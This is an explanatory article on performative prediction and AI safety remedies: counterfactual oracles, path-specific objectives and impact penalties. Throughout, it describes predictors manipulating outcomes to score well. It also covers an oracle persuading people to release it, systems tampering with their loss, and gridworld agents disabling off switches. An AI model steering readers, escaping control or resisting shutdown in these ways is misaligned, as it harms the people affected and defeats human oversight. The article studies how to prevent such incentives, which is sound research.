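# Scoring a predictor as if it had no influence, or penalizing the influence it has

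## How a prediction can change the outcome it is scored on

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Sociologists and economists had described the effect by the mid-twentieth century. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought it into machine learning and gave it its present name, which echoes the philosophers' term for utterances that perform an act, such as a promise.

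The effect is a problem for anyone who trains a predictor by rewarding accuracy. If the prediction can change the outcome, the predictor can score well either by working out what will happen or by publishing whatever makes the outcome easiest to predict. One remedy computes the predictor's loss on the outcome that would have occurred if nobody had seen the prediction. Another keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the size of the prediction's effect.

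In the leading example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default, the bank responds with a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The forecast is self-fulfilling because it helps produce the default that later confirms it. A forecast can also be self-defeating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who believe their navigation app and all take the route with the shortest predicted time, jamming that route. They make the forecast wrong by acting on it, without trying to game the app.

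A self-defeating forecast is recorded as an error, which someone will try to fix, but a self-fulfilling one is recorded as a success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies, so the prediction is recorded as correct.

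This problem has become more pressing because AI forecasts are now good enough for people to act on. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that start-ups already offer such forecasts on demand.

### Why honesty normally pays

The usual way to grade a forecaster is a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that turns a stated probability and an observed outcome into a score, built so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier loss is a simple one. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. A forecast of p then costs (y − p)², and lower is better. If the event's true chance is q, the expected loss comes to

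q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term measures how uncertain the event is. It peaks at 0.25 for a fair coin and is zero when the outcome is certain. The second measures how far off the forecast is. As long as q is fixed, the forecaster cannot change the first term and can bring the second to zero only by reporting p = q. Honest reporting is then the only optimal strategy, which makes the rule "strictly" proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

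The argument requires q to stay fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly, supposing that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without stating it.

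If the forecast p can influence the event, q becomes a function of p, called the response function and written f(p). It is the chance of the event once people have read p and reacted. The uncertainty term becomes f(p)(1 − f(p)), which the forecaster can now change.

### A film that a forecast can make or sink

Take an invented film. The numbers and the arithmetic are this reference's own, though the straight-line response has the same form as one that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their simulations. With no forecast published, the film has a 0.6 chance of being a hit. Now a well-known forecaster publishes a probability p. Cinemas book more screens if p is high and fewer if it is low, and the chance of a hit becomes

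f(p) = 0.12 + 0.8p

A forecast of p = 0.6 is honest here because the formula then gives 0.6, so the forecast is accurate both before and after publication. A forecast that stays accurate after its own publication has had its effect is called a fixed point, and some researchers treat this as the standard of accuracy in its own right. The film's fixed point equals its chance with no published forecast, but in general the two differ, and then "honest" needs a more careful definition.

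Substituting f(p) for q in the expected Brier loss gives

0.12 + 0.56p − 0.6p²

The table splits that loss into its two terms for a few forecasts.

| Published forecast p | Chance of a hit afterwards | Uncertainty term | Error term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.1056 | 0.0144 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.2304 | 0.0036 | 0.234 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.1824 | 0.0016 | 0.184 |
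| 1 | 0.92 | 0.0736 | 0.0064 | 0.08 |

The honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing a certain hit lowers the penalty to 0.08, the least any forecast can achieve, even though the announcement is false because the film still has an 8% chance of flopping. The whole improvement comes from making the outcome more predictable, which lowers the penalty by about 0.166, while the forecast's error adds only 0.0064.

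The score itself does not favor hits. A forecast of 0 makes the film very likely to fail, and its penalty is 0.12, half that of the honest forecast. A forecast of 1 does better than 0 only because this film was already more likely than not to succeed, so the forecast can bring it closer to certain success than a forecast of 0 can bring it to certain failure.

A slope of 0.8 is a strong response, but weaker ones also distort the incentive. With the fixed point still at 0.6, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.63 at a slope of 0.2 and 0.8 at a slope of 0.4. From a slope of about 0.44 upward, which is well short of total influence, the forecaster scores best by claiming certainty with a forecast of 1.

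Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested something close to this kind of cultural market. They built a website where 12,207 people could hear and download music by bands they had never heard of, and they showed participants an inverted version of the songs' true popularity. For most of the songs, the false popularity became real over time. Participants saw popularity figures, not forecasts, so the experiment does not give a slope for the film, but it shows that a false number about what people like can come true because people saw it.

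The film example is harmless. In a more serious one from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these forecasts would be accurate if published. If we apply the Brier loss to their curve, the forecast of 0.1, which would probably leave the bank fine, has an expected loss of 0.09. Forecasting that a run is certain has the lowest expected loss, 0.054, and raises the chance of a run to about 95%.

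### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier loss, and any honest forecast short of certainty, there is a response function that makes that forecast the only fixed point and yet lets another forecast score better. This holds even when the response is damped, meaning that a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability. Such cases are not rare. If one draws smooth response functions at random, then under fairly mild conditions the probability is zero that a best-scoring forecast short of certainty is also a fixed point.

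The size of the distortion varies. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the best-scoring report differed from the true distribution by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities. This is a toy model, and nobody knows how strongly real outcomes typically respond to predictions, so the figure suggests that the effect may not be negligible but doesn't estimate its size for any actual forecaster.

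Yes-or-no questions are a partial exception. If the designer knows an upper limit on how steeply the world responds to a prediction, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a scoring rule under which the best report is as close to accurate as the designer likes. But the stakes under such a rule are very uneven. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and they prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this problem. With three outcomes, no rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, and for weak responses the remaining error grows at least in proportion to their steepness.

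Sometimes no honest forecast exists, so no scoring rule can reward one. In a stylized Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one-half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above one-half is then wrong because officials act on it, and a lower one is wrong because they do not.

### Having influence and having a reason to use it

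A prediction has influence if the outcome's probability depends on what the forecaster publishes. This is determined by readers and the world. Whether the forecaster has an incentive to use that influence depends on the objective. The incentive exists when a forecast can earn a better score through its effect on the outcome. The film forecaster has both influence and the incentive to use it, but a forecaster can have influence without the incentive.

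Suppose the forecaster never thinks about screens or audiences and each year publishes last year's hit rate for films of this kind. If the first forecast is 1, 92% of that year's films are hits, so the next forecast is 0.92, which yields a hit rate of 0.856, then about 0.80, and so on down toward 0.6. Every forecast changes the films' chances, the early ones by a lot, but nobody chose any of them for its effect. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several procedures of this type, which hold the distribution of outcomes fixed while choosing the forecast, and show that under suitable conditions they settle at or near a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, which one they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting forecast.

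Influence can also be welcome. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this as a case where the institution intends its predictions to change the outcome. A forecast that a pupil will drop out has served its purpose if the pupil graduates. The worry is about a predictor that gains from choosing its forecasts for their effects. Such a predictor gains by making outcomes more predictable, which has no particular connection to anyone's welfare.

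Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the scoring-rule paper, describe an extreme form of that worry in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They consider oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They argue that human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under an AI's control. This is speculation about systems far more powerful than a film forecaster, but the same arithmetic applies as in the table above.

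They also call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it takes the effects of its answer into account when choosing the answer, and "consequence-blind" if it does not, even though a consequence-blind oracle's answers may have just as large an effect. An objective that rewards influence does not guarantee a consequence-aware system. A predictor trained only on historical data has no examples of its own forecasts changing the result, and Hudson and Treutlein think it unclear how such a system will behave once people read its forecasts. Analyzing the incentive shows which forecast would score best, but not whether a given system will find it. A more capable predictor is more likely to.

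### The two remedies as formulas

Both remedies change the objective. Let ℓ(p, y) be an ordinary loss such as the Brier loss, and let Y(p) be the outcome after the forecaster publishes p. Let Y₀ be the unshown outcome, which would have occurred if nobody had read or acted on the prediction. Ordinary scoring minimizes the expected value of ℓ(p, Y(p)), where p is both the forecast and a cause of the outcome. The film forecaster's gain comes from p's effect on the outcome.

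The cut objective deletes it:

minimize E[ ℓ(p, Y₀) ]

Here E is the expected value. The forecaster is scored on what happens when nobody sees the forecast. In that case, the film is a hit with probability 0.6 whatever the forecast says, so the forecast's effect on the world cannot change the score. The idea comes from proposals for "counterfactual oracles", AI systems that answer as though nobody will read the answer.

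The influence penalty leaves the second appearance in place and charges for it:

minimize E[ ℓ(p, Y(p)) ] + λ · I(p)

I(p) is the measured influence of the prediction, relative to a baseline such as what happens when nobody publishes a prediction. This approach is related to "impact measures", which penalize an AI system for how much it changes its surroundings. For the film, one natural choice of I(p) is the gap between the chance of a hit after publication and the 0.6 chance without publication. That gap is zero for the honest forecast and 0.32 for a forecast of 1. The weight λ sets how heavily influence is penalized relative to inaccuracy. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary loss, and the best forecast is again 1.

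## The case for scoring as if the prediction had no effect

People who favor the cut objective want to break the link between a forecast's effect on the world and its score, and to change nothing else. The forecaster keeps its ordinary loss, and people keep reading its forecasts.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The best-known design of this kind is Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and can affect the world only through its answers. At least one possible answer would trick or persuade people into releasing it, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximizes reward will therefore give that answer.

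One precaution would be to switch the oracle off before anyone reads what it wrote, so that nothing its answer causes can earn it a reward. It would then have no reason to manipulate people, but no reason to be right either. The counterfactual oracle restores the reason to be right by scoring a few answers that nobody sees. It works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity F that someone can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
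2. The oracle settles on an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to withhold the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call withholding an "erasure" and give it a small probability.
4. If the draw does not withhold the answer, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If the draw withholds the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system records it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

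As a formula, the reward is

I · S(F, o)

where S is the scoring rule (here a higher score is better) and I is 1 in a withheld episode and 0 otherwise. Only withheld episodes can earn anything, so the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. In those episodes F cannot depend on o, which restores the condition under which proper scoring rules reward honesty.

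The oracle must choose its answer before the draw, without being able to predict the result. If it could predict that people would read the answer, it would have no incentive to write anything useful, because it would score zero whatever it wrote. Since it can't, it prepares its answer for the case in which nobody reads it, and people get that same answer if the draw allows them to read it.

Suppose the film forecaster works this way and one forecast in ten stays hidden. The expected loss of a forecast p is then

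0.1 × [0.24 + (p − 0.6)²]

The honest forecast of 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.024, and announcing a certain hit incurs a loss of 0.04. Under ordinary scoring, the loss for the false announcement was only a third of the loss for the honest forecast. Changing the withholding rate would multiply both losses by the same factor, so the best forecast would still be 0.6.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as a coin toss between two modes. In "read mode" the answer can affect the world, but the reward is always zero. In "reward mode" the reward depends on the world, but the answer cannot affect the world. The system therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the outcome.

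Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6, and for which the network predicted 6, made 7.8. The network was trained only on episodes in which its forecast was withheld. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not when forecasts were published, because it had learned to predict what the companies would earn if nobody read the forecasts. The experiment shows what the design computes but hardly tests its safety, since the worry is about predictors that can work out how their forecasts affect outcomes, and this simple network could not.

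The design restricts what people can ask. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the episodes where the answer is withheld. Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, gives a way around this for a funder choosing among AI safety projects. The funder commits that, if the answer is withheld, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others.

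People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. For a similar reason, the post requires every episode to end, with its reward settled, before the next question. An oracle that optimized for later rewards could use its current answer to influence them.

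*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people can read every answer. The system relies more on that model as a result, because there are no real episodes with withheld answers to correct it.

### The same procedure as ordinary machine learning

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe their proposal in terms of escape and reward. Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates it in terms more familiar in machine learning. Supervised learning means training a system on examples that come with the correct answer, called the label. In Dai's version, a withheld episode is one randomly selected as a training example.

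During such an episode, only an automatic system sees the output, and it only measures the distance between the output and the label. The output must not influence the label, although the people who produce the label may see the question. Training never stops, so the predictor can adjust as the world changes.

The random draw matters most. Dai quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed a closely related scheme. Christiano argues that if the learner cannot tell which cases will become training data, the training cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them must behave well on the others. Developers usually train a system on old data and then use it on new cases that may be different, but here the training cases are a random sample of the cases people bring to the system. This guarantee covers the questions the system faces, and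 so the answers it gives, but not what happens after people read an answer. That is why the company forecasts were exact in withheld episodes and wrong in published ones.

Dai does not think the scheme makes an oracle safe by itself, because training might produce a model that pursues something other than a low loss on the current episode. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the loss and that a capable system might interfere with it. This led Dai to a stricter requirement, that training produce a system that minimizes its loss while acting as if it had no causal influence on the label, even in cases where it could find some. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that training would readily produce one. Whether training produces a system that follows the objective is a separate question from whether the objective itself rewards influence.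 Researchers have a formal test for the latter.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The test uses a causal influence diagram, a map of causes and effects around a decision. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent what determines its score, and structure nodes represent everything else. Arrows show influence, except that an arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

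For the film, one chain of arrows runs from the forecast to the number of screens, to the film's success, and then to the score. Another arrow runs directly from the forecast to the score, because the score compares the forecast with the result.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. A variable has one if an optimal system improves its score by affecting that variable. Making this definition precise requires isolating the part of a decision's effect that passes through a single variable.

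*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results both directly and by changing attendance. We can isolate the effect of attendance by imagining that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online. The test results in this case are a "nested counterfactual", a hypothetical in which one variable takes its value from another hypothetical.

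Now let X be any variable, U the system's total utility and c the information it has when it decides. Let X_d be the value X would take if the system made some other decision d. Then X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is a d such that

E[ U(X_d) | c ] ≠ E[ U | c ]

A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from the available information. On the right side, the system follows its optimal policy and nothing is altered. On the left side, it follows the same policy, but X behaves as though the system had chosen d. If the two sides differ, the system's effect on X is contributing to its score.

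We can apply this test to the film. Under ordinary scoring, the best forecast is 1, with an expected loss of 0.08. If we keep that forecast but set the film's chance of success to the 0.6 it would have been after an honest forecast, the expected loss rises to 0.4, so the predictor has an instrumental control incentive on the film's success. Under the cut objective, the best forecast is 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.24. That loss stays the same whatever happens to the film after publication, so the predictor has no such incentive.

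The diagram alone is often enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forward) runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some numbers that fit the diagram. Without such a path, the incentive is impossible whatever the numbers are. A path shows that the incentive is possible, but not whether it is present or how strong it is.

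They apply the criterion to a recommender system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. One path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user more predictable. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then still gains by choosing posts the user would like, but no longer gains by changing the user's opinions.

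The criterion for an instrumental control incentive ignores side effects by design. If X doesn't affect the score, there is no such incentive on X, even if every optimal policy changes X in the same way.

### Cutting one path and keeping the rest

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this analysis into a general recipe for training. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if designers would struggle to specify a reward for it and deliberately manipulating it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. There may be no ethical ranking of beliefs, or nobody may trust the designers to write one. Market prices can also be delicate, because a system that deliberately moves them may be breaking laws against market manipulation. The rest is "robust", and an ordinary reward can deal with it.

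The path-specific objective requires a default action, ā, and a reduced diagram, which omits the arrows that carry the action's effects into the delicate state. The objective for an action a is the change in utility from doing a instead of ā, counting only the effects that travel along the remaining arrows. If the system will act again later, the designers also have to assume a policy for those later actions.

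Their Proposition 1 establishes that the reduced diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The proof applies the path criterion: once the arrows are gone, no chain leads from the action into the delicate state. The proposition also gives the objective a simple form. If Z is the delicate state and Z_ā is the value it would take after the default action, the objective equals, up to a constant that does not affect the choice,

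U(a, Z_ā)

This is the utility of doing a in a world where the delicate state develops as if the system had done ā. Designers can therefore keep the reward they already have and replace only the delicate state's values when they compute it. Farquhar and colleagues call the distribution of these replacement values the "natural distribution" and offer three ways of estimating it:

- A *policy baseline* computes how the delicate state would develop if the system followed some trustworthy default policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulation.
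- A *state baseline* applies a rule for how the delicate state tends to change from one moment to the next.
- A *fixed state* keeps the delicate state at its current value, which is reasonable if designers expect it to change little.

However the replacement value is chosen, it must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns. In multi-step problems, these estimates also rest on assumptions that experiments alone cannot confirm.

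The default should not depend on the system's current policy either. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) shows what can happen when it does. It formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's in which the replacement values come from the system's own expected behavior, a scheme that Farquhar and colleagues generalize. In one example, an AI can make ten paperclips, which leads people to press its shutdown button, or it can shut itself down, in which case nobody presses the button. Its utility favors making paperclips if the button is not pressed and shutting down if it is. If the AI makes paperclips, it would have done better to shut down, taking the button press as given. If it shuts down, it would have done better to make paperclips, taking as given that nobody pressed the button. Neither action is optimal, and neither are its two other options, which involve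 pressing or destroying the button. The only solution is to choose between making paperclips and shutting down at random, with equal probability.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate their objective with a small invented world in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts, but the agent still earns a small reward. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river to get past. The person's position is the delicate state.

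| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state estimate, so it evaluates each plan as if the person will stay where they are. Barging then appears to gain nothing, because the short path would still be blocked, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1.

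If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent's starting point changes and it takes the short path for a reward of 10. In a test of this, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then made use of the result, which raised its average reward to 1.43. On a scale that subtracts 11 for barging, the ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific agent gets 1, and the version that makes random mistakes gets 0.9.

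In a world this simple, designers could add the penalty for barging themselves, as the authors acknowledge. Their method is for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write. The example shows how the objective behaves, but it gives little evidence about whether designers could identify the delicate state in a realistic setting.

Not intending to affect a variable is different from trying to keep it constant. Suppose a person is standing on a path. The path-specific agent does not use the person's position as a means to anything, so it has no reason to push them or hold them in place. An agent whose reward depended on keeping the person on the path would gain by stopping them from stepping aside.

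The difference matters more with opinions. Suppose designers train a recommender to keep a user's political views constant. It would then score higher by hiding an article that might change the user's mind. In a causal diagram, the requirement adds an arrow from the user's views to the score, which creates a path that makes a control incentive possible. A recommender with a path-specific objective has no incentive to control those views, though its posts may still change them as a side effect.

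The authors therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that effects nobody is aiming for be unlikely to do harm. They compare a suitable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense because people already live with influences pulling in many directions. In their own simulation of a recommender, however, users' preferences drifted even when the system had no incentive to change them.

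### From agents to forecasters

A forecaster is a much simpler case than an agent moving through a world, because its only action is to publish a forecast. The delicate state is whatever people do in response, such as booking screens or withdrawing money, and the natural default action is to publish nothing. If we cut the arrow from the forecast to its readers, the forecast can affect the score only through the scoring rule's comparison of it with the outcome. The path-specific objective is then the score of forecast p in a world where readers behave as if they had never seen it. The outcome in that world is Y₀, the unshown outcome, so minimizing the loss against Y₀ is exactly the path-specific objective.

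In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw this as a "twin network", which places the actual world beside a copy in which nobody reads the answer. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends only on the answer and the copy. No path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so by the path criterion the system has no instrumental control incentive on the actual world.

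Proponents also point out that in ordinary supervised learning, the labels don't depend on the system's answers. This stops being true when labels start to arrive after people have acted on the predictions. On this view, the cut objective, which scores predictions as if they had no effect, restores a condition that most machine learning takes for granted.

Withheld episodes amount to a policy baseline carried out in the real world. Nobody has to simulate what cinemas would do without a forecast, because in those episodes they don't get one. The cruder estimates can be used here too. A state baseline for the film might assume that bookings grow at their usual rate as the release approaches, and a fixed state would assume that bookings stay at today's level.

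The default determines which question the forecaster answers. With Taylor's choice, the forecaster would treat the reaction to its usual forecast as given, and its best forecast would be a fixed point. The bank run described earlier has three fixed points, and the objective would give no reason to prefer one over another. With "publish nothing" as the default, the objective has one best answer.

### Why its supporters prefer it

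Much of the appeal of the cut objective is that it has no penalty weight for a designer to set too low, which would leave the forecaster with a reason to steer events. The designer of a counterfactual oracle must still choose a withholding rate, which affects how fast the system learns, but the best answer is the same at any rate above zero.

This approach also doesn't require anyone to rank outcomes. The designer of the film forecaster doesn't have to decide whether a hit is better than a flop, or the designer of a recommender which opinions people should hold. Farquhar and colleagues present this as the main advantage of their approach over trying to write a better reward. They concede that designers must still make a complicated ethical decision about which parts of the world to treat as delicate. That decision is easier for a forecaster than for most agents, because the designer can treat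 everything readers do in response to a prediction as delicate.

The answer also has a clear meaning, since it is what the system expects to happen if nobody reads it. That expectation is well defined even when no published forecast can be accurate. In the stylized Covid-19 example, officials' reactions make every published forecast wrong, but a system can still estimate the probability of an outbreak if no forecast is published.

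Scoring a prediction as if it had no effect is most useful for warnings. People who ask about future risks usually hope to prevent them, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that they therefore want predictions that turn out to be self-defeating. Ordinary scoring gives a low score to a successful warning because the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Scoring as if the warning had no effect judges it by what would have happened if nobody had heard it.

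The drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that it might not mean anything real to its readers. A forecast that a company will make 6 is accurate for a year in which nobody reads it, but an investor who does read it still has to work out that the company will now make 7.8.

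## The case for penalizing measured influence

The cut objective gives the forecaster no reason to raise that company's profit from 6 to 7.8, but also no reason to avoid raising it. People who favor an influence penalty want a forecast to score worse the more it changes the profit.

Penalizing measured influence comes from AI safety research on side effects, which are changes a system causes while pursuing its goal because its objective ignores them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers choose a baseline, often what would happen if the system did nothing, and penalize deviations from it.

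### From low impact to attainable utility

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worried about very powerful systems with simple goals. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing everything the AI must not do, they proposed giving it the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures impact on the world, and μ is the penalty weight. They want u to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach and R to have no upper limit, so that success at the task can never outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

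Their baseline is a world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it does not. Some atoms will always differ between the two cases, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe a world only by a long list of variables, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their definitions of impact is

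R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

where V_w is one complete set of values for the list. R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any such set. With so many variables, almost every set is extremely improbable, so this version mainly catches an AI that makes one particular future much more likely.

Because R compares probabilities, it doesn't count accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then votes differently and decides a very close election. The effect is large, but the probabilities estimated beforehand hardly change, so the impact counts as low.

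Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by what remains possible after the agent has acted. Their agent receives its task reward minus β · d(s; s′), where β is the penalty weight, s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation d is the "relative reachability" measure:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

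S is the set of all states. The term reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, shrinks with every step the agent needs to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The formula gives the average loss of access to states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase cuts off every state in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred vases cuts off many more.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended this from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalizes changes in its ability to pursue them:

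penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could expect to collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing only that reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide this penalty by a scaling term so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The agent then receives its task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty.

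The auxiliary rewards do not have to resemble anything people want. In small simulated worlds, randomly generated rewards were enough to prevent side effects, and in one of them five were enough. Turner and colleagues explain this by the overlap between goals. For example, breaking an expensive machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine, including goals the designers never thought to write down.

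### Choosing a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight

Every penalty in this family requires choosing a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and a weight. Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time.

The *starting state* baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. This baseline goes wrong when the world changes by itself. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Nobody can restore the dish once the person has eaten it, so an agent penalized for lost reachability takes the sushi off the belt, which researchers call interference.

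The *inaction* baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never done anything. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But this baseline can cause a different problem, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty while the vase is intact. It can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

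Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent receives the penalty for the rescue once, so it gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, the designer has to simulate what follows from both the action and doing nothing. Otherwise an agent could put a vase on the belt and receive no penalty when it breaks two steps later.

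Krakovna and colleagues scored performance from 0 for the unwanted behavior to 1 for the best. An agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those two worlds mostly test whether a badly designed penalty creates new problems. In a third world, the agent could take a shortcut by pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. An agent with no penalty scored 0 there, while relative reachability and attainable utility came close to 1 with every baseline. Both measures did well in all three worlds when combined with the stepwise inaction baseline.

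An older deviation measure, which records only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed the box test. Pushing the box in any direction is irreversible, so the measure gave the safe route and the harmful one the same maximum penalty.

Designers must also decide whether to penalize gains as well as losses. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. Attainable utility preservation penalizes both, because an agent that expects people to shut it down could pursue more goals by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses would not discourage that. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any change did not. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements.

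The weight separates the effects that a task requires from those it does not. It should be low enough that an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, but high enough that it won't walk through a vase to save a little time. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best on a measure hidden from the agent. Their results therefore show what these penalties can do with a well-chosen weight, but designers outside a gridworld will rarely have such a measure to help them choose one.

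### The same recipe for a forecaster

For a forecaster, doing nothing means publishing nothing. Let P_p be the probability distribution of the outcome after the forecaster publishes p, and P_∅ the distribution if nobody publishes a prediction. The influence penalty is then

I(p) = D( P_p, P_∅ )

where D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. For the film, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.32 for a forecast of 1, as before, and 0.04 for a forecast of 0.65.

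Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising outcomes drawn from one distribution would be to someone who expected the other. It is about 0.264 for the forecast of 1 and 0.0034 for the forecast of 0.65. The first forecast's divergence is nearly eighty times the second's, although its gap is only eight times as large. A designer who wants to tolerate slight effects and penalize large ones heavily would therefore prefer the divergence.

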